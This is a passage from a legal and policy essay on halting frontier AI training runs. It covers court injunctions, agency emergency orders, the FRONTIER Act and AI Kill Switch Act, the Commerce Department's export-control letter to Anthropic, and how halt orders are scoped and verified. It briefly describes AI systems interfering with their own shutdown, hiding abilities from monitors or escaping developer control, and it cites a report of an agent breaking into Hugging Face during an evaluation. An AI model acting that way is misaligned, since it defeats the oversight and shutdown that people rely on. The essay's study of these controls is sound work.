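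On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block the state's AI nudification ban. In a two-page order, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), he wrote that a delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate". He set a hearing for August 19, and on September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm, in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also thought the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's case-tracking page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

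Mike Masnick criticized Frank's reasoning in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), pointing out that companies often challenge laws just before they take effect and that xAI faced penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI appealed, disputing that it had delayed, and on October 2 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The court may have disagreed with Frank about the delay, or thought that xAI's free-speech argument was strong enough to outweigh it.

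Earlier in the year, the Eighth Circuit had upheld the refusal of an injunction against another Minnesota law, on deepfakes, because the challenger had not adequately explained her delay. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a politician named Franson challenged the law 16 months after it passed. She argued that the legislature had since amended it, but the amendments had changed only its timing and penalties.

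An agency can usually explain a delay of a few weeks. It can show the judge a log of interviews, document requests and legal reviews, and point out that the developer hid the run. In the Telegram case, the SEC got its temporary restraining order on the day it asked, even though Telegram said the two sides had been talking for 18 months. The currency's launch was weeks away, so the SEC could point to a specific event it had to prevent. An AI agency that had known about a run for months would find it harder to explain why stopping it was more urgent on day 80 than on day 30.

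Developers would probably also argue that the agency should have known earlier. Companies publicise new data centres, and Musk announces Grok's progress online. In New York, the state's public list would show whether the company had registered. An agency that ignored such signs for two months might have trouble blaming the developer for all of the delay.

Congress could not solve this just by telling judges to presume irreparable harm, as it does in trademark cases. In May 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota denied a company a preliminary injunction, despite its strong showing of trademark infringement, because it had known about the infringement for months before suing. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet notes in *plaintiff delay affects irreparable harm and balance of equities* (2026) that the judge did not mention the presumption, but that other courts have held that delay can rebut it.

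### Saving time through drafting

The most useful change is to require notice before training starts, based on the number of operations the developer plans to use. A developer that failed to report a run would then be in violation from the first day of training or earlier. If notice were due 30 days in advance and an employee came forward 20 days before the start, a 10-day TRO would prevent the whole run. California's definition of a frontier developer already counts computing power that a company intends to use. For a model that is trained continuously, the law could require a new notice every few months or after each further 10^26 operations.

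Advance notice does little to reveal a run that a developer is determined to hide. Requiring cloud companies and chip suppliers to report very large orders would do more, because it would give the agency a source of information other than the developer.

A waiting period lets the agency do some of its legal work before the run begins. Suppose a developer must file a report and then wait 30 days. If the agency spent 14 days on the report, found a serious problem and got a TRO 10 days later, it would stop the run before it started. If the judge refused a TRO and took 45 days to grant a preliminary injunction, the developer would have trained for 29 days and 68 per cent of the run would be left, compared with 17 per cent when the agency first hears of the run on day 30.

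A waiting period mostly burdens developers that obey the law. They can file early for a big pretraining run, but this is harder for post-training, where engineers often decide what to try next after seeing the latest results. The Olmo team repeated each post-training stage with different settings, and a month's wait before every attempt would have turned nine days of work into many months. A sensible law would apply the waiting period to large new runs and require only prompt notice of further training.

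Expedited hearings are only a partial solution. A federal statute, section 1657 of title 28, already requires courts to expedite requests for preliminary injunctions. A reporting law could go further and require a ruling within 28 days of a TRO, the longest the order can last with one extension. That would close the seven-day gap in the example. But nobody can easily punish a judge who misses a deadline, so the law would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Continuing the halt automatically would protect the agency, but it could keep an innocent developer's chips idle because a court was busy.

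A designated court would avoid disputes like Florida's over where a case belongs, and its judges could learn how training works before an emergency. Merger law goes partway, by having the chief judge of an appeals court pick a trial judge for an urgent case. The 2024 law that forced TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban went further, sending all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court still took seven months. The Supreme Court then heard the case and ruled within a week, two days before the ban was due to begin. The ban's fixed start date seems to have hurried the judges more than the choice of court did. A waiting period before training would also give the court a fixed date, since training could lawfully begin when the period ended.

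The law could also let the agency's own lawyers go to court, as the SEC's do. In an emergency this might save only a few days, but it would remove the risk that a referral sits at the Justice Department for weeks.

### After pretraining

An agency that halts a run after pretraining can still prevent a good deal, because much of a model's skill comes from post-training. Epoch AI estimates that newer reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, $2 million of improved post-training makes a model with $20 million of pretraining as good as one with $200 million. A halt just before post-training could therefore keep a model much weaker than its pretraining alone would suggest, and the preventable-share formula would understate what the halt prevented.

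A court may also be able to stop the developer from using the finished model internally, releasing it or giving the weights to another company. These activities can go on for years, so an order that comes too late to affect training may still be useful. The developer can also make the model more capable without more training, for instance by letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys rules based on training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on inference, the computing a model does in use. It accepts the thresholds for spotting powerful models early, but not for governing them afterwards.

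At this stage too, whether a judge can act depends on what the law forbids. New York's ban will extend to deployment and operation, so if the developer has not filed by day 91, a judge will still have a violation to stop. Under a law that banned only unreported training, the same developer could use its finished model freely and would face only a fine.

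## Halts ordered by an agency without a court

An agency needs several days to get even a fast temporary restraining order, and the judge may refuse it. A legislature can avoid both problems by letting the agency issue the order itself, as Brazil's data protection authority did against Meta. Under an agency emergency order, the developer has to halt first and then persuade someone to lift the order. The US government has already used such an order against a frontier developer, under an export control law.

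### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

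Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, reconstruct the next day from interviews with unnamed officials. Senior officials met on the morning of Friday, June 12, and then spoke three times with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the bypass was narrow, but the officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, felt they had proof, and urged him to withdraw the model.

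At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

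The letter did not forbid training, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that controls on the weights could keep some of Anthropic's own researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, pointed out that it would also have been easy to evade, since an American user could forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

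The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the government had begged the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the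 restrictions. Anthropic gave more detail than the government did, but it also had the most to lose, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that could be used to check either account.

The legal basis was just as contested. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first making a public rule. According to Just Security, officials have used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department relied in the letter on a regulation covering exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies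 essential to national security.

The regulation applies to a short list of countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

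The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on enough of the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, were controlled technology. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers.

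No court settled the matter. Anthropic did not sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger is mostly limited to arguing that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

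Anthropic negotiated instead. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. On June 26 Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists the company's promises to the government, including early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government research.

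While the models were offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether the department had held rival models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills of their own about five weeks later.

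### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary must put the facts and reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for measuring the danger, its staff must apply them to the case. Every order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. These rules cover most of what the four House members had asked Lutnick about.

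The U.S. House bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must concern a single incident involving a weapon, a cyberattack, certain crimes or a loss of control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be some way off.

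This greatly changes what the government must prove. A model that can already help someone make a virus more contagious arguably presents a risk today, even if nobody is likely to misuse it for a year. The bill also sets no minimum probability, unless courts read one into the word "material". The secretary might therefore be able to act on the 2 per cent chance of disaster that could fail the likelihood test in *Winter*.

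The secretary can also issue a provisional order before making the full finding, based on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The table shows how the bill's time limits would apply to the 90-day run if the employee took the virus test to the department on day 30 and the secretary acted the next day.

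| Day of the run | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 | The developer receives a provisional order and stops training |
| 41 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 71 | Last day for a decision, if the developer made its request on day 41 |
| 76 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 166 | A final order issued on day 76 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

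The developer could lose 135 days before the first renewal. The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. To get a faster decision, a developer could request its hearing on day 31, and the secretary would have to decide by day 61. The provisional order would then lapse within a week unless a final order replaced it. At the hearing, the department must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate", and the secretary can choose the officer who runs the hearing.

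Courts cannot ordinarily review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a judge might never consider whether the facts justified it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Read literally, the exception would not cover a developer that accepts the power as valid but claims the secretary used it as punishment. However, in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court required Congress to speak clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, so a judge would probably hear that claim too.

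A developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge may suspend the order only after determining that it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This seems to rule out the usual temporary pause, which a judge can grant to a party that is likely to win.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's maximum for breaking its general reporting rules. Anyone who wilfully disobeys could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The order can cover existing checkpoints and, by default, models derived from them. A court asked to enforce it would not require proof of irreparable harm.

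This power does not depend on whether the developer has reported the run. If the employee brings only the chip records and knows of nothing worrying about the model, the secretary has evidence of an unreported run but not of catastrophe. The secretary could argue that a company hiding a run may be hiding a danger, but the company could have other reasons for secrecy, such as keeping its plans from competitors.

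A developer outside the reporting system might also escape the bill's main source of warnings. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. But a company that ignores the registration rule may well ignore the requirement to hire an assessor too.

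### What section 8 leaves to other laws

Subsection (l) makes section 8 the only federal route to a halt over imminent catastrophic risk, and it binds even the president. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The Justice Department could still go to court under section 4 over a missing registration.

It is less clear whether the subsection would have prevented the June letter. Anthropic would have argued that officials acted out of fear of a major cyberattack, a danger that belongs under section 8. The department could have replied that it acted because of the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, or that it never expected $1 billion in damage. As written, the subsection gives officials a reason to describe a danger as less than catastrophic, because they could then use export law, with no deadline for lifting the order.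 Obernolte could close this gap by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model on any safety or security ground.

### Homeland Security and the European Commission

Lieu introduced the other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop.

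The secretary could act only after an AI system had interfered with its own shutdown, hidden its abilities or actions from monitors, escaped its developer's control, or unintentionally killed at least 10 people or done $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

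This developer could reach a judge much sooner than one under section 8, but the power is poorly suited to training runs. It applies to companies that make their system available to others, and the listed measures concern access and use. It also excludes events during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to OpenAI's agent breaking into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered even that incident, although Homeland Security could answer that the test stopped being controlled when the agent got out.

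Failing to report an incident would not trigger a shutdown order either, though the secretary could refer the failure to the attorney general for a lawsuit. If Congress passed both bills, they would conflict, because section 8 bars any other federal halt based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing it expressly refers to section 8. Lieu's bill contains no such reference.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it request that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and make the company's commitments binding. It must normally give the company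 at least 10 working days to respond, but not if the matter is too urgent. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a court suspends it.

The AI Act also contains a reporting duty much closer to the one in the invented case. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing in advance, the notice can be due well before training ends. The part of Article 93 that enforces specific duties covers documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not this notification. The power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to its supply to the European market. A developer that failed to report a run could therefore face a fine and perhaps lose access to that market, but Article 93 gives the Commission no clear power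 to stop the training.

### Mine inspectors and workplace inspectors

The US Labor Department has used both kinds of power for decades. Under section 817 of title 30 of the US Code, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to get miners out of the affected area. The inspector does not need a judge's approval, and the area stays closed until an inspector finds the danger has passed. The operator can appeal to an independent commission.

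A workplace safety inspector who finds a dangerous machine in a factory cannot close the factory. Under section 662 of title 29 of the U.S. Code, the inspector warns the employer and the workers and recommends that the labor secretary ask a federal court for an order. A temporary restraining order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days. When Congress wrote this law in 1970, it considered letting the Labor Department close workplaces itself. According to the Supreme Court in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), opponents thought this power too drastic to give to officials, and Congress left it to the courts.

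Mine inspectors know the mines, which may justify their greater power. The law requires them to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year, whereas most workplaces go years without a visit. Frontier AI, like mining, has few operators and the potential for very large accidents, but no American inspector regularly visits the developers. Officials deciding whether to order a halt would often depend on an informant, as they did in June, when the warning came from a company that invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models.

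Mining law is also a more useful model than section 8 for unreported runs, because it allows halts for procedural failures. Under section 814 of title 30, an inspector who finds a miner without the required safety training must order that miner out until the training is complete. The inspector need not show that the miner was about to cause an accident. If an operator misses the inspector's deadline for correcting a violation, and the inspector sees no reason to extend it, the operator must withdraw people from the affected area until the violation is corrected. An AI agency with a similar power could order a developer to file its report within, say, five days, and suspend the run only if the developer missed the deadline.

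### Acting first and hearing later

The Constitution requires due process before the government takes someone's property, and this usually means a hearing. The leading case on emergency exceptions is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). It concerned a 1977 law that required the interior secretary to order an immediate stop to surface mining that endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. An operator could ask for temporary relief, and the secretary had to answer within five days.

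The Supreme Court disagreed with a trial judge in Virginia who thought that the law's criteria were too vague and that five days was too long. Protecting public health and safety is one of the oldest grounds for acting without a prior hearing, and the law gave inspectors reasonably specific criteria and operators a prompt chance to respond. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes, as officials do under any regulatory programme.

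Section 8 would probably survive a similar challenge, but it is less favorable to the company. A developer could wait 30 days for an answer after requesting a hearing, six times as long as the mine operators could. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let bank regulators suspend a bank's president and take up to 90 days to decide his case. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so the regulators had more than their own suspicions to rely on. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without any outside check.

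*Hodel* gives less support to an immediate halt over a missing report, because a missing report is not an emergency. *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) gives more. Massachusetts imposed a 90-day licence suspension, without a prior hearing, on any driver who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. It reasoned that a police officer was unlikely to be wrong about whether a driver had refused, that the driver could get a hearing the same day, and that the threat of suspension encouraged drivers to take the test.

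The same reasoning largely applies to a developer that withholds a report. An agency can easily check whether it received one, and the threat of a halt encourages the developer to file. The main differences are that stopping a frontier run costs the developer far more than a licence suspension costs a driver, and that the developer might reasonably dispute whether it had to report. A court might therefore want the agency to hear the developer first. Two days' notice would probably be enough and would put little burden on the agency.

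### Speed, error and misuse

Supporters of agency halts point out that AI systems act quickly. Lieu argues that models can "go rogue" and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that praised Lieu's bill, notes that no law ensures a developer can turn off a system that escapes its control. An agency's power to order a halt can also work quickly, as it did with the June letter. Officials went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, and a better safeguard was in place less than three weeks later.

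But a court might not have been much slower. In the Telegram case, the SEC got a TRO on the day it asked, and a judge shown a credible danger could have acted over that June weekend. An agency order also saves little time on an unreported run, because the agency still has to confirm what the developer is doing. If avoiding the Justice Department and the court saved four days, and the agency stopped the 90-day run on day 36 instead of day 40, it would prevent 60 per cent of the run instead of 56 per cent. The larger advantages are that the agency doesn't have to prove irreparable harm and that its order can last much longer than a TRO.

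Those advantages also make mistakes harder to correct. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The letter may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap, but a judge would at least have asked the department to reconcile it with the centre's reported view. Judges can be misled too, as the SEC's case against Debt Box showed, but the judge in that case could lift his order and require the agency to pay.

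Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided the law protected developers from favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

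Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. In February and March, after a dispute over military uses of its models, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down the supply-chain designation in August for violating the company's constitutional rights. She called the government's evidence for its actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

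This doesn't prove that the June letter was also retaliation. The officials who pressed Amodei seem to have believed the danger was real, and they lifted the controls within weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

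The risk of misuse is greater if developers rarely go to court. Anthropic fought the blacklisting but negotiated over the export controls, and HSF Kramer's lawyers suggest that other companies may also get faster results by cooperating. A developer that needs its model back within days can't wait months for a ruling, so it may agree to conditions that no law requires. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. Under section 8, a secretary could use a 45-day provisional order in the same way and let it lapse before a court could review it.

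The power to halt training over a missing report would be safer to give an agency than the power to halt it over a predicted catastrophe. It would be harder to abuse, because the developer either filed or did not, and can end the halt by filing. It is also less necessary, since a court could do nearly the same job almost as quickly if the law removed the need to prove irreparable harm. An agency needs its own power mainly when waiting even a day or two for a judge would be too dangerous. In those cases the law could limit the agency's order to 14 days, like a TRO issued without notice, and require the agency to get a court's approval before extending it.

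## What a halt order says and how it is checked

A halt order has to specify which jobs the developer's engineers must stop, and someone outside the company has to be able to check that they did. In federal courts, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction and temporary restraining order to give the judge's reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids or requires, without referring to the complaint or any other document (Elias, Muller, Rantanen et al., 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*).

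An order to "comply with the reporting law" or to stop "the run described in the complaint" would probably fail this test. A large developer may run hundreds of jobs at once, including small experiments and the computing that answers its customers, and a reporting law allows almost all of them. A good order identifies the run as the company's staff would, by its cluster, job name and latest checkpoint. If the agency knows none of these, the judge can first order the developer to disclose them. The music publishers failed to restrict Anthropic's training partly because the order they requested was too vague.

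### Who must obey

Under Rule 65(d), a halt order binds the developer, as well as its officers, employees, agents and lawyers once they have notice of the order. It also binds anyone else with notice who is "in active concert or participation" with them. This matters because many developers train on rented chips, and the cloud company running the data centre could stop the run if a developer ignored the order.

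Judge Alison Nathan's ruling in *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* (2015) is a useful precedent. After record companies shut down the music site Grooveshark, someone launched a copy. A New York judge issued a temporary restraining order against the copy's operators. Two companies that register web addresses obeyed by disabling the site's addresses, but the operators kept registering new ones, eventually through a Swiss firm. The record companies then served the order on Cloudflare, which directed visitors to the site and helped it load faster. Cloudflare replied that the order did not apply to it. The next day, an anonymous user set up the newest address on Cloudflare's service.

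Cloudflare argued that its systems worked automatically and that the site would survive without them. Nathan rejected both arguments because Cloudflare knew about the order and was helping the operators break it. In her view, neither its motives nor whether another supplier could have done the same mattered. She distinguished *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), in which an appeals court had declined to enforce an injunction against a website that simply left defamatory posts online.

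A cloud company could argue that, like that website, it made its contract before the order and had done nothing new since. But to keep a large cluster running, the company has to keep supplying power and cooling and replacing failed chips, so a court would probably treat it like Cloudflare. A court would find it much harder to bind a firm that only sold the developer chips a year earlier.

The agency should serve the order on a particular cloud company instead of asking the judge to bind every possible supplier. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, the court doubted that it could name "service providers" in an injunction, although providers that knowingly help a defendant disobey one still risk contempt. In another case, the digital rights group EFF (2022) objected to an injunction that purported to bind hundreds, perhaps thousands, of internet businesses that were not parties.

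### From filing to deletion

A judge can choose among several orders, or combine them.

| Order | What it prevents | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| File the report and continue | Further secrecy | A few days of staff work |
| Save a checkpoint and pause | New abilities from further training | Idle chips and a later finish |
| Finish, but do not release | Use by customers and other outsiders | Lost sales once the model is ready |
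| No internal use | Staff using the model for research or to build its successor | Slower work across the company |
| Delete the model | Any later use or theft of the deleted copies | The whole cost of the run |

A ban on release can be milder than a pause. If the judge imposed one on day 40 of the 90-day run, it would hardly burden the developer until training ended 50 days later, and the agency could use that time to read the late report. But neither a ban nor a pause would, on its own, protect the public if thieves might steal the weights or if staff were already using the model in dangerous ways, so the judge might also have to restrict use of the day-40 checkpoint.

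A complete ban on internal use would stop staff from testing the model and repairing its safeguards, so it needs an exception for safety work. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could include one, because the U.S. House text lets the commerce secretary limit an order to particular people, uses or channels of access. The secretary could also tie an order to a missing safeguard, for example by forbidding internal use only until the developer has secured the servers holding the weights.

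Deletion is the only one of these orders that nobody can undo, and it would destroy evidence the agency may want to examine. A judge would therefore have little reason to order it before the case ends. A safer choice is to encrypt the weights and split the key between the developer and someone the court appoints, so neither can use the model alone.

### What a pause costs

The size of the invented run gives a rough idea of how many chips a pause would leave idle:

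1. The run performs 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. That is roughly 3.9 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in the large clusters of 2024 and 2025, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 97,000 chips, or 100,000 in round numbers.
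4. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the cluster costs 100,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $6 million a day.

A 14-day TRO would therefore cost about $84 million in idle chips, and the whole run would cost about $540 million. At $2 per chip-hour the TRO would cost $67 million, and at $3 it would cost $101 million. Newer chips do more work per hour but cost more to rent. The largest runs now probably use more computing than this one, and idling a cluster worth five times as much would cost $30 million a day.

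The developer can reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. If half of them served customers or ran experiments that were worth doing anyway, the daily cost would fall to about $3 million. A narrow order should allow this, because leaving chips idle does not in itself benefit the public.

The chip price leaves out other costs, such as staff time and any delay in restarting. If 500 people work on the model and each costs the company $1 million a year, their time comes to about $1.4 million a day, although most would have other work to do. Restarting should usually take hours, since training software resumes from checkpoints after faults. It could take longer if the developer had lent the chips to another project or given up its rental contract.

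The largest cost may be the developer's lost lead. Suppose the finished model would bring in an extra $20 million a day until a competitor's better model replaced it. A 14-day delay would not change the competitor's schedule, so the developer would lose 14 days of those sales, worth $280 million, which is more than three times the cost of the idle chips. But the loss could be close to zero if the developer is well behind its competitors or would have spent those two weeks on testing anyway.

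A pause does no lasting damage to the model. Compensation could cover idle chips and wasted salaries, if anyone were required to pay it. It's much harder to restore a company's lead or bring back researchers who left for a competitor during the pause.

### Who pays for a mistaken halt

A private company that wins a TRO or preliminary injunction must normally post security, often called a bond, to pay the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Rule 65(c) exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies. If federal lawyers stopped the run for 14 days and the court later found that the developer had no duty to report it, there would be no bond to repay the $84 million.

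The developer would also struggle to recover the money by other means. The U.S. Department of Justice's *214. Injunctions*, an archived manual for its lawyers, explains that damages normally cannot exceed the bond unless the injured party proves malicious prosecution. In *Buddy Systems Inc v Exer-Genie Inc*, an appeals court called it well settled that without a bond there can be no damages for a wrongful preliminary injunction. The SEC had to pay $1.8 million in the Debt Box case as a sanction for misleading a judge, and an agency that made an honest mistake would not normally owe such a sanction.

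The White House's *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* makes it federal policy to demand security from people who seek injunctions against the government, so that taxpayers do not bear the cost of wrongful orders. A halted developer could likewise argue that its shareholders should not bear that cost.

State attorneys general are not exempt from the bond requirement in Rule 65(c), but the judge sets the amount and could make it very small.

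Congress could instead promise to repay part of the cost of a wrongful halt, perhaps up to the rental price of the idle chips. This would be fairer to developers and would give officials a reason to check their evidence. It might also make officials too cautious, since a single mistake could cost more than the agency spends in a year. The case for repayment is strongest when the law never covered the developer, and much weaker when the developer hid a reportable run.

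### Orders that follow a model's descendants

If an order names only one set of weights, the developer can change them slightly and claim to have a different model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act addresses this by extending an emergency order to any model made by modifying the named one, unless the secretary decides otherwise. The bill's list of modifications includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging with another model, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

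The other clause covers derived models, meaning any model developed after the developer receives the order and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers a model computes while working on an input). A developer therefore could not use the halted model to write millions of answers and then train a new model on them.

Suppose the developer receives an order on day 50 that names the day-40 checkpoint. The order covers a fine-tuned version of that checkpoint whether the developer made it on day 45 or day 55. It automatically covers a separate model trained on the checkpoint's answers only if the developer built that model after receiving the order. If the model existed earlier, the secretary would have to name it.

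The phrase "substantial part" will cause disputes, because developers often train new models partly on text generated by older ones. If that text made up 5 per cent of the training data but gave the new model most of its coding skill, both sides would have a reasonable argument. The order applies to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them, so its clauses do not bind an unrelated company that trains on the model's public answers.

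These clauses apply only to emergency orders. A judge who halted an unreported run under section 4 would have to write similar terms into the injunction, in enough detail to satisfy Rule 65(d). The judge would also have to explain why an order covering only the original weights would be too easy to evade.

### Checking that training has stopped

The simplest check is a sworn statement in which an executive who knows the facts says when the job stopped, which checkpoints exist and where the company keeps them. Lying in the statement is a crime, and the employee who first reported the run may know the truth. But a company that hid a training run from the government may not be reliable, so the court would also want records from outsiders.

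A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, so the power company's meter would show a large drop if all the chips stopped. The meter helps much less if the developer switches the chips to serving customers. The court would then need the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, along with cloud bills that might show whether the developer had moved the run elsewhere.

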